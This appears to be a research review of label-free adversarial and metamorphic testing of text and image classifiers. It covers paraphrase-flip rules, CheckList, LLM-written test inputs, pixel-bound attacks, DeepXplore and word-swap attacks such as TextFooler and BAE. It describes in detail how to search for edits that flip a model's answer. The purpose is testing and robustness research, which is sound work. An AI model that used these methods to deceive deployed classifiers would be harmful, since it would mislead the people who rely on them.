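Sentiment analysis has the most relations (32), followed by question answering without a supporting text (25) and translation (24). Some tasks, such as working out which words refer to the same person, have only one. These counts are a poor measure of how thoroughly researchers have studied each task, since 20 of the 32 sentiment relations come from a single paper. The catalogue also lists close variants separately, such as replacing words with synonyms and replacing only nouns with synonyms.

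Some entries in the table have exceptions, unlike the rule about squares. For example, an exclamation mark usually makes praise sound stronger, but it can make it sound sarcastic. Other entries have conditions that the tester must check. For the last row, the tester has to know that x₁ implies x₂, which is the kind of fact a ground-truth label records. Without labels, the tester can use the model's own verdicts. A violation then shows that at least one of the model's three verdicts is wrong, but not which one.

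### Paraphrases that flip an answer

A relation tells the tester what to check, but not which of the countless possible paraphrases will make the model fail. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, developed a way to search for them. They call an altered text x′ a semantically equivalent adversary if it means the same as x and the model gives it a different answer:

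SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and h(x) ≠ h(x′), and 0 otherwise

SemEq is 1 when the two texts are equivalent. Neither condition involves a ground-truth label.

To produce paraphrases, they translated each sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. The translation models assign a probability P(x′|x) to each English sentence that could come back, which favours sentences that are both faithful and natural. But these probabilities aren't comparable between sentences. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share the probability and each one gets little. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

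S(x, x′) = min( 1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x) )

Suppose the translation models produce a paraphrase with probability 0.01. If they reproduce the original sentence with probability 0.02, the paraphrase scores 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. If they reproduce the original with probability 0.4, the paraphrase scores only 0.025, because the models are 40 times as likely to produce the original wording.

The search tries paraphrases on the model until the answer changes or the score drops below a cut-off, τ. Ribeiro and colleagues chose τ = 0.0008 after asking crowd workers which candidate pairs had the same meaning. In one example, a model that answers questions about images answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question began "What colour" or "Which color". It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", but that question is a poor test because it is ungrammatical.

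Nie (2019) points out in *Reading Group Blog* that this is trial and error, with no gradient to guide it. But it works on a model whose internals the tester can't see.

### From single cases to rules

Reading thousands of flipped sentences one at a time is tedious, so Ribeiro and colleagues turned them into search-and-replace rules. They started with the smallest change that produced a flip, such as "What" to "Which". They then created variants that included the neighbouring words, such as "What color" to "Which color", and variants that replaced specific words with parts of speech, such as "What" plus any noun to "Which" plus the same noun.

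They discard a rule unless at least 90% of the sentences it produces keep their meaning according to the score. The bare rule "What" to "Which" fails this test because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, they choose a set R of at most B rules that maximizes:

Σₓ max over r in R of [ S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)) ]

Here r(x) is the sentence that rule r produces from x. Each sentence counts once, for the highest-scoring flip that any chosen rule produces, so a redundant rule adds nothing. Suppose rule 1 flips sentences 1 to 5, rule 2 flips sentences 1 to 4, and rule 3 flips sentences 6 and 7, all with equal scores. The best pair is rules 1 and 3, even though rule 2 flips more sentences than rule 3. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but adding the rule that raises the total most at each step guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about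 63%, of the best possible total.

Finally, people read the rules and reject those that change the meaning. They quickly catch mistakes that the scorer makes. For example, one rule that passed the scorer turned "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?", but it also turned "What is on?" into "What is in?".

These are some of the rules they found for three models:

| Model's task | Rule | Example | Correct answers flipped |
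|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | "is" → "was" | "Ray Charles is legendary" | 4% |
| Film-review sentiment | "movie" → "film" | "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" | 2% |
| Questions about images | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | "What color is the jet?" | 3.9% |
| Questions about images | "color" → "colour" | "What color is the tray?" | 2.2% |
| Questions about a passage | "?" → "??" | "How long is the Rhine?" | 3% |

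Adding a second question mark raised the model's answer for the length of the Rhine from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000". The percentage of answers a rule flips can understate its strength, because the rule may apply to few questions. Nie notes that if only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", a rule for that word that flips 2.2% of all answers works every time it applies.

The last column also shows where the evaluation used labels. Ribeiro and colleagues searched only among inputs that the model had answered correctly, so every flipped answer was a new mistake. The same search could run on unlabelled reviews, but their sentiment model got 22.1% of its validation examples wrong, so about one search in five would start from a wrong answer and could correct it.

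Two experiments compared the method with people. In the first, crowd workers had ten attempts to reword a sentence so that the model changed its answer but the meaning stayed the same. On film reviews, the workers succeeded in 25% of cases and the automatic method in 26%. When workers instead picked the best of the method's top five paraphrases, the success rate was 33%. People and the method often succeeded on different sentences. The workers changed an average of 43 characters per review and the method changed 9, so people restructured sentences in ways that the translation models didn't.

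In the second experiment, 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten rules of their own, then vetted the automatically generated ones.

| | Questions about images | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by the participants' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by automatic rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
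| Time to write rules | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Time to vet automatic rules | 10.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Automatic rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

The times don't include the computer's search. The first row is also a weak baseline, since people had only about 15 minutes per task, and Nie remarks that linguistics students would have made better experts. Still, the automatic rules flipped three to five times as many answers. The acceptance rates show that the vetting mattered, because people rejected more than half of the rules for questions about images.

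Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. On inputs altered by those rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. The test used the same rules as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models could cope with other rewordings.

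### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) organised such tests into a method called CheckList. The tester lists the skills a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and tests each in up to three ways.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, so it needs labels. With a template, one decision labels hundreds of examples, because every sentence built from "I didn't [positive verb] the [thing]" is negative. Invariance tests and directional expectation tests check metamorphic relations, so they need no labels. Ribeiro and colleagues used unlabelled tweets to airlines to run these two kinds of test on three commercial sentiment services and two research models trained on film reviews. A model failed an invariance test only if its prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, and it failed a directional test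 only if the score moved by more than 0.1 in the wrong direction.

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Add praise, score must not fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
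| Add criticism, score must not rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

These figures describe the systems as they were in November 2019. No service was best throughout. Google's score often rose after an insult such as "You are lame", while Microsoft's almost never did.

They also tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa that judge whether two questions are duplicates. Both models beat human accuracy on the task's standard benchmark, but reversing the order of the questions changed 4.4% of BERT's answers and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. BERT broke logical implications such as transitivity in 9.7% of tests, and RoBERTa did so in 8.5%.

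The team behind Microsoft's service then spent about five hours with the method. They came up with roughly 30 tests, about half of them label-free, and found many bugs they hadn't known about in a product they already tested heavily. In a separate two-hour study, 18 people tested the BERT question-pair model. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with the list of skills found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. However, the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the results support the list of skills but provide no evidence about the label-free tests.

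### Letting language models write the follow-up inputs

In CheckList, a tester could write "I really [blank] the flight", get suggestions such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret" from a language model, and sort them by hand. Newer tools have a model write the entire follow-up input.

LLMorph implements 36 of the 191 relations. Ordinary code handles 15, such as adding spaces or appending an unrelated sentence. For the other 21, Cho and colleagues gave the language model Hermes 2 an instruction, such as to paraphrase the text and output nothing else. Hermes 2 usually writes grammatical sentences, so the tester doesn't have to filter out nonsense.

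But a fluent sentence can still break the input relation. When the tool had to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise. Bad follow-ups were the most common source of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' 561,267 tests. They hadn't formally checked how well Hermes 2 followed the relations. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models under test, and a model may handle its own phrasing better than other text, which would hide failures.

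*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines two additions to the usual process. One uses explanations of the model's predictions to guide the changes to the text. This resembles the gradient attacks, which also look for influential words. The other is a separate check of the follow-up's meaning before the test counts.

Language models can also propose the relations themselves. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies published up to April 2026. Of these, 70 used metamorphic testing on language models, 34 used language models to help with the testing, and some did both. Publications in both groups rose steeply after 2024. In the second group, some systems extract candidate relations from documentation or source code. Others use an agent, a language model that acts in several steps, to repeatedly write tests, run them and revise them based on the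 results.

Researchers also use these relations to test more than single sentences. For chatbots, they shuffle, remove or repeat earlier turns of a conversation. For models that turn questions into database queries, they run the queries and compare the results, which avoids judging whether two pieces of text mean the same. A narrower question, for example, should return a subset of what the broader one returned. One benchmark for agents likewise checks whether two equivalent requests leave the system in the same final state, without comparing the wording. Terragni expects such comparisons to produce fewer false alarms in tests of generated code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

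## Why are label-free attacks easier to apply to text than to images, and where are they harder?

Metamorphic relations work well on text because a tester can describe an edit in words, predict roughly how it will affect the meaning, and so state how the answer should behave. Altered inputs are also easier to produce for text. Gradient attacks work well on images because it is easier to search for adversarial changes, and a tiny change to every pixel usually leaves the subject of the picture the same. A tester can therefore count a new prediction as a mistake without looking at the picture, although this advantage is weaker than it first appears.

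### What makes text easier

Tests of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules showed that people can quickly check a written change such as "movie" to "film". A gradient attack on even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph can change 3,072 numbers, which nobody can judge by reading them.

Judging the altered input itself isn't easier for text than for images. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), people classified unaltered reviews as positive or negative, and 88.78% of their answers matched the ground-truth label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), evaluators agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Digits are unusually easy to classify, but the comparison shows that a picture can be easier to judge than a piece of text.

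Text has a bigger advantage when the attack is meant to change the correct answer. Adding "not" to a short review usually reverses its sentiment, but no edit that simple turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5. To make such pictures, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, searched the training data for the most similar image of a different digit, tried small rotations and shifts to line the two up, and altered the original to resemble the match. This took minutes per image and often failed.

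Unlabelled inputs are plentiful for both text and images, so their supply doesn't explain why label-free attacks are easier to apply to text. A stronger argument is that many language tasks share the same relations between inputs, such as paraphrase, so a tester can reuse one paraphrasing tool for all of them. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) reused the same five word-level attacks on five tasks, including sentiment analysis and duplicate-question detection, while building AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts. But some edits don't carry over between tasks. They added random links to film reviews but not to question pairs, because a link might affect whether two questions mean the same thing.

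### How far a pixel bound protects the label

An image attack normally limits how much each pixel can change, and researchers assume that changes within that limit leave the correct answer the same.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They automatically altered 100 digits at each of two limits on how much a pixel could change, 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers altered others by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits. They then showed 40 people a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit.

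| Limit per pixel | Method | Alterations that changed the digit people saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

So the same limit can allow both meaningless noise and a change that turns the image into a different digit. When the digit changes, the model should change its answer. If it doesn't, Tramèr and colleagues call the image an invariance-based adversarial example. A label-free search for changed predictions can't find this failure, because the prediction stays the same.

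Training a network to resist small changes made the problem worse. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the automatic alterations that succeeded at 0.3, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its test predictions would still match the original image's label under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations at that limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade ones.

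A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place an image closer to images with the same correct label than to images with a different one. Anyone who had it could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. The same argument applies to measures of similarity between texts.

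The limits in the MNIST experiment are large. Researchers working with CIFAR-10 photographs usually allow a change of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images, then a record, under a standard set of attacks with this smaller limit. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

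The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four human judges gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the judges gave the same answer as the network, so its answer was reasonable. The rest were too ambiguous to classify.

The judges were just three members of the research team, and some of the images were hard to classify even before the attack. But the judges' accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, so the attack itself caused much of the confusion. GPT-4 would have been a poor substitute for the judges, because it gave the original label for 44% of the attacked images, while they averaged about 64%.

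The guarantee is probably more reliable for ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on networks trained to resist them fooled people more easily. One likely reason is that meaningless noise no longer works on these networks, so the attack has to alter features that people also use. Ordinary networks fail under much smaller changes, as in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

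### Lighting, rotation and disagreement between models

As with text, a tester can also use image changes that people can describe. Darkening a photograph of a road can change every pixel by a large amount, but the road still bends the same way. Small rotations and light fog or rain don't change the correct answer either. Each change has to stay within a sensible range, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and heavy fog can hide the road.

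Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, combined changes of this kind with a gradient search and used disagreement between models as the test oracle. The method starts with an unlabelled image that several models classify the same way. It then changes the image until one model, j, gives a different answer from the rest. To do this, it searches for an image x that maximizes:

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ · n(x)

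Fₖ(x) is the probability that model k gives to the class that all the models originally predicted. The sum runs over every model except j, so the first term keeps those models at their original answer, while the second pushes model j away from it. The third term, n(x), is the output of a neuron that the tests haven't yet activated, and including it steers the search toward using more of the network. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. None of the terms uses a ground-truth label.

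At each step, the program calculates how the objective changes with each pixel, then applies only the kind of change the tester has allowed. To change the lighting, it brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. The tester can instead have it cover part of the image with a rectangle or add small black patches that look like dirt on the lens.

Pei and colleagues tested three models on each dataset, with 2,000 starting images and only lighting changes:

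| Task | Disagreements found for each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073, 1,968 and 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996 |
| Steering a car | 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 |

In one driving example, the model correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker version. The method found a disagreement within a second, on average, on an ordinary laptop.

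The table counts disagreements between models, but someone still has to work out which model is wrong in each. The count also depends on how varied the disagreements are. In one test on digits, adding the neuron term reduced disagreements from 871 to 776, but the altered images differed more from their originals.

The method also needs models that differ enough to give different outputs for the same input. Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with near-copies of it. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When they differed by 100 images, it took an average of 616 steps, and with 10,000 it took 257. A tester who has only one model and a slightly retrained copy may therefore find little.

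Disagreement works as an oracle for text too, but the tester would need another way to search.

### Whether altered text keeps its meaning

Even the smallest edit to a text is visible, so text attacks try to preserve the meaning instead. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested how well nine word-swapping attacks do this. They attacked classifiers trained on film and service reviews, then showed 378 people the altered reviews mixed with unaltered ones. The participants gave 71.86% of the altered reviews their original label, 17 percentage points less than for the unaltered ones.

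Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, checked four of the same attacks, or close variants, on long IMDB reviews.

| Attack | How it finds replacements | Original label kept (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Sentiment kept (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings | 85.9% | 93% |
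| Genetic | Repeated selection and recombination of altered reviews | 84.2% | 86% |
| SememePSO | A database of word meanings | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | A language model fills in a blank | 55.4% | 82% |

The length of the reviews probably explains part of the difference. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which sounds like praise on its own, but people who read the whole altered review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score. A one-line review has no other text to show the original sentiment after a bad swap, and Dyrmishi and colleagues included shorter texts. They also counted each person's answer separately, while Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings and left out reviews whose average was exactly neutral.

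The BAE results show the risk of relying on a language model for fluent replacements. Three of the nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study used one to fill in blanks, and people gave the original label to only 55.4%, 55.4% and 71.1% of the resulting reviews. In "a [blank] film", "good" and "bad" are both fluent. The models in those three attacks were small and filled one gap at a time. A newer model that can follow an instruction to preserve the meaning should do better, but bad follow-up inputs from Hermes 2 were still the most common source of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' tests.

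People in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study also noticed many of the edits, judging 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered. That would matter to someone trying to get a message past a human reader, but an awkward sentence can still be a fair way to test for mistakes if its meaning is clear.

Even people find it hard to change a classifier's answer without changing the text's meaning. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 people to do this for 170 IMDB reviews by replacing individual words, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The participants saw the classifier's response after each attempt, with the words that affected it most marked in colour. They changed its answer on 48.8% of the reviews. According to a separate group of raters, only 58% of these altered reviews kept their original sentiment.

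By contrast, 90% of the participants' unsuccessful attempts kept their sentiment. Plausibly, participants often changed the classifier's answer by making a negative review more positive, or the reverse, so the new answer was right. A label-free attack that looks only for changed predictions would also count such edits as successes.

### The 90% figure in AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the altered texts they generated were invalid or ambiguous. Their breakdown doesn't support this, because they discarded most of the texts before anyone read them. One automatic filter removed the successful word-level examples that failed to fool two other models, which were between 41% and 64% of them, depending on the task. Another removed texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed. The second filter may be a sensible precaution, but neither shows whether a text's meaning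 changed.

Only about 15% to 23% of the word-level examples reached human readers. Five people read each one, and it passed if at least four gave the original label. The percentages below are recalculated as shares of the examples that people read.

| Task | Too little agreement | Agreed on a different label | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 36% | 18% | 53% |
| Duplicate questions | 37% | 31% | 68% |
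| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 45% | 26% | 71% |

For the two tasks not shown, readers rejected 58% and 70% of the examples. More than half of the word-level examples that people reviewed failed the check, which is a serious problem but well short of 90%. Some would have failed even unaltered, since individual annotators got only 80% to 89% of ordinary examples right, depending on the task.

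The type of edit made a large difference. On film reviews, people rejected about 65% of the SememePSO examples but only about 22% of those from TextBugger, an attack that mainly introduces typos. Typos are easy to spot, but readers can usually tell which word was meant.

Some edits are even less likely to change a text's meaning. For certain tasks, Wang and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a random link or the phrase "and true is true". They treated these edits as valid by definition and didn't send them to the annotators. All ten models they tested scored lower on this group than on any of the five groups of word-level edits. Each group covered a different mix of tasks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but an edit can be effective without risking a change in meaning.

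### Attacks on the similarity filter

Many text attacks use a second model as a filter to check whether an altered text keeps its meaning. Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that this filter can be fooled too. As in Ribeiro and colleagues' search, an attack succeeds when the prediction changes and the similarity score is at least τ. But if the filter wrongly scores two texts as similar, the attack counts the filter's mistake as a failure of the target model. In one of Morris's examples, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The target model correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the filter scored the two sentences as similar.

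Morris measured how often filters can fail by attacking them directly. The attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold τ. He varied τ and compared this attack's success rate with that of an ordinary synonym attack on a target model. A good filter blocks antonyms but lets synonyms through. Morris combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

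He tested two filters on nine combinations of dataset and target model. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, scored between 0.383 and 0.730. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, scored between 0.290 and 0.590. The sentence encoder did better in every combination, though once by only 0.001. BERTScore had previously beaten sentence encoders on a set of deliberately tricky paraphrases, so good results on a benchmark don't guarantee a filter will work against an attack.

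At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most reported adversarial examples may be real failures of the target model. But the comparison doesn't measure what share are real, because nobody checked whether each successful synonym swap kept the meaning.

The antonym attack has its own weakness, because replacing three words with their antonyms doesn't always reverse a sentence's meaning. In another of Morris's examples, a film that may "please those who love" loud pop songs became one that may "displease those who hate" them. These two changes partly cancel out, and both versions end with science-fiction fans leaving in disgust, so a classifier is right to label both negative.

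Similarity filters are less reliable on long texts. Changing one word affects the similarity score of a long review less than that of a short one, even if the word is "not". TextFooler deals with this by comparing only the 15 words around each change.

AdvGLUE shows that a bad example can get past both a filter and human readers. For changes to whole sentences, Wang and colleagues kept the examples with the highest BERTScore and then had people check them. One published example began as a pair of questions, one asking whether someone can learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26 and the other at 24. The attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now ask about the same age, but the benchmark still gives "not equivalent" as the correct answer.

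### The cost of searching

The search itself is clearly easier for images. A gradient shows how to change every pixel at once, and the result is still an image. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 gradient steps per image in one of their standard tests. In text, a 20-word sentence with ten replacements for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions, and the gradient is only a guide to which ones to try.

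Mozes and colleagues counted how many times each method queried the classifier to produce a successful example that kept its sentiment. BAE needed an average of 293 queries, TextFooler 515, the genetic attack 3,558 and SememePSO about 141,000. People needed 10.9, not counting the queries used to colour the words. These attacks had no access to the classifier's internals, so the gap between 40 steps and thousands of queries reflects the attacker's access as well as the difference between text and images.

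For a film-review classifier, a tester can write the relations that its outputs should satisfy and easily generate thousands of altered reviews, then spend most of the effort checking that the meaning hasn't changed. For an image classifier, the search can run with little supervision once the tester has chosen a pixel limit or a range of lighting. The tester needs to check that choice again when the network becomes harder to fool, because the attack may have to change what people see in the image.

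## Which failures do label-free and label-dependent attacks each find and miss?

If an edit preserves the correct answer but changes the model's prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. If the prediction stays the same, it could be right or wrong. A label-free attack therefore finds errors that depend on the wording, but misses errors that the model makes both before and after the edit.

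### How much error a flip rate proves

Let F be the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model changes its answer. Let e₁ be its error rate on the source inputs and e₂ its error rate on the follow-ups. If the change preserves the correct answer, every flip involves at least one error, so:

F ≤ e₁ + e₂, and therefore (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ F/2

The average error rate is at least half the flip rate. If a classifier flips on 12 of 100 reviews, at least 12 of its 200 answers, or 6%, are wrong.

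The real error rate can be much higher. A consistent error is the same wrong answer to both the source and the follow-up input, so it adds two wrong answers without causing a flip. If C is the share of pairs with a consistent error, then in a task with two classes:

(e₁ + e₂)/2 = F/2 + C

If the classifier above also makes consistent errors on 5 of the 100 reviews, 22 of its 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 11%. With more than two classes, a model can give two different wrong answers to the same pair, which raises the total.

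F puts no upper limit on the error rate. A classifier that always answers "positive" never flips, yet it gets half of a balanced set of reviews wrong. The error rate can even be 100% with no flips, if the classifier always gives the opposite of the correct answer.

However, accuracy on the follow-ups can differ from accuracy on the originals by at most F, because only a flip can turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A tester who has labels for the originals can therefore work out a range for the error rate on the follow-ups. If the classifier gets 14% of the originals wrong and flips on 5%, its error rate on the paraphrases must be between 9% and 19%.

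Testing several paraphrases of each review can reveal more errors. If a model labels six of ten versions positive and four negative, at least four answers are wrong. But even ten identical answers can all be wrong. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average consistency scores of 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1 on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, across repeated runs and reformulated prompts, but a model could score that high by repeating the same mistakes.

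### Consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that persist when a model answers the same question many times. They recorded the model's most likely answer, then sampled 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

They tested nine sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this holds for newer models, consistency checks will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

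Tan and colleagues also measured how well existing methods detect each type of error. One method, semantic entropy, groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its score is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This is partly because self-consistent errors have no spread by definition, so their entropy can never be higher than a correct answer's.

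Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model would expose many self-consistent errors, because when Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues instead used the second model's internal values to build a better detector, which they had to train on labelled answers.

Rewording a question might expose some errors that resampling doesn't, so these figures don't show how many errors a paraphrase test would miss. In a small test reported in *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) put 50 yes-or-no questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rearranged each one. "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" became "Considering penguins, would it be common to find one in Miami?" The model got 12 of the original questions wrong, but only 6 answers changed after the rewording, so at least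 6 of the wrong answers stayed the same.

### Metamorphic tests compared with labels

Cho and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of the two approaches. They used LLMorph to apply 36 metamorphic relations to four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, rating the sentiment of film reviews, and identifying how two entities in a text are related. They sampled 1,000 inputs for each task from a labelled dataset and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In 18% of the 561,267 tests, the model's outputs violated the metamorphic relation.

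The violation rate depended more on the relation than on the model. GPT-4 violated relations in 14% of tests, Llama 3.1 in 18% and Hermes 2 in 21%, while the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from swapping two entities whose relationship is asymmetrical. For example, if the model says the first person is the second's parent, it should say "child" after the swap.

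The metamorphic tests didn't use the labels, but Cho and colleagues used them afterwards to check whether the model's answer to each source input was correct. This sorted the tests into four groups:

| Task | Neither check finds a fault | Only the label does | Only the relation does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Questions about a passage | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
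| Film-review sentiment | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Relations between entities | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |
| Overall, approximately | 53% | 27% | 11% | 10% |

The overall figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The last two columns add up to more than the 18% violation rate, apparently because Cho and colleagues averaged the results in different ways.

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relations missed nearly three-quarters of those errors. A violation was only weak evidence against the source answer, because the source answer was wrong in only about 48% of the tests with a violation. In the rest, either the follow-up answer was wrong or the test itself was flawed.

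The entity task probably makes labels look better at finding faults than they are. Two entities in a text can be related in several ways, but Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the label, so a model could give a correct answer that didn't match. Averaged over the other three tasks, labels alone found a fault in 19% of tests and relations alone in 15%.

On film reviews, the relations flagged 27% of tests and the labels flagged 18%. Some of the extra violations may be false alarms, because the models gave sentiment scores, and a stronger synonym can reasonably raise a score.

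The label check covers only the answer to the source input, while the relation also involves the answer to the follow-up, so the two aren't strictly comparable. A tester who copied each source label onto its paraphrase and checked both answers would catch every error behind a flip, as well as the consistent errors that the relation misses, provided the paraphrase preserved the correct answer. For invariance tests, the 11% that only the relation caught therefore shows the value of testing more inputs, not that comparing two answers is a better oracle than a label.

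A directional relation can still reveal a failure that class labels don't record, because a model's score can move the wrong way while its predicted label stays correct.

Accuracy measured against labels can also hide how much a model's answers vary. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 answered 80.6% of the original questions correctly, and its most common answer across all versions of each question was correct 82.1% of the time. Yet its most common answer differed from its answer to the original on 12.7% of the questions. Accuracy changed little because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

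### False alarms and repeat runs

Cho and colleagues reviewed 967 violations by hand, about three from each combination of model, task and relation, dividing them among three of the researchers. They judged 62% to be real failures. This figure doesn't estimate the rate for all violations, because the sample weighted every combination equally and most violations came from a smaller number of relations. In *LLMORPH*, the false-alarm rate ranges from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

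The study's published counts vary slightly, but not enough to affect the conclusions. Its introduction gives 937 reviewed violations and a rate of about 60%, and its table of results by relation covers 549,548 tests instead of 561,267.

If 62% held for all violations, about 11% of the tests would contain a real failure, and the flip-rate argument would prove an average error rate of at least 6%. The argument also works for relations that require different answers, because a violation still means that at least one answer is wrong. The error rate on source inputs, measured with labels, was about 37%, far above this minimum, though the entity task partly inflated it.

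False alarms most often occurred because the follow-up input changed the meaning too much or, when the answer was supposed to change, too little. Others came from errors in comparing the outputs. In the question-answering task, 31% of false alarms occurred because the similarity model failed to match "unknown" with a different wording of the same answer. In the entity task, 24% occurred because two different answers were both acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. The inference task had no such comparison errors because the model had to choose from three fixed answers.

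The false-alarm rate wasn't unusual for this kind of testing. The rates Cho and colleagues collected from 15 earlier studies of language software ranged from 0% to 57%.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a violation might also be a one-off. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 tests that had produced a violation and ran each nine more times with the same source and follow-up inputs. Counting the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten, including 28% that failed every time, while 8% never failed again. They didn't rerun the tests that had passed, so they couldn't tell how many violations a single run misses.

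A violation that recurs when the test is rerun isn't necessarily a real failure. Among the violations the researchers reviewed, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. The rate was 46% for false alarms caused by a bad follow-up input, because each run reused the same bad text. Rerunning is better at exposing false alarms caused by faulty output comparisons, which rarely recurred in every run.

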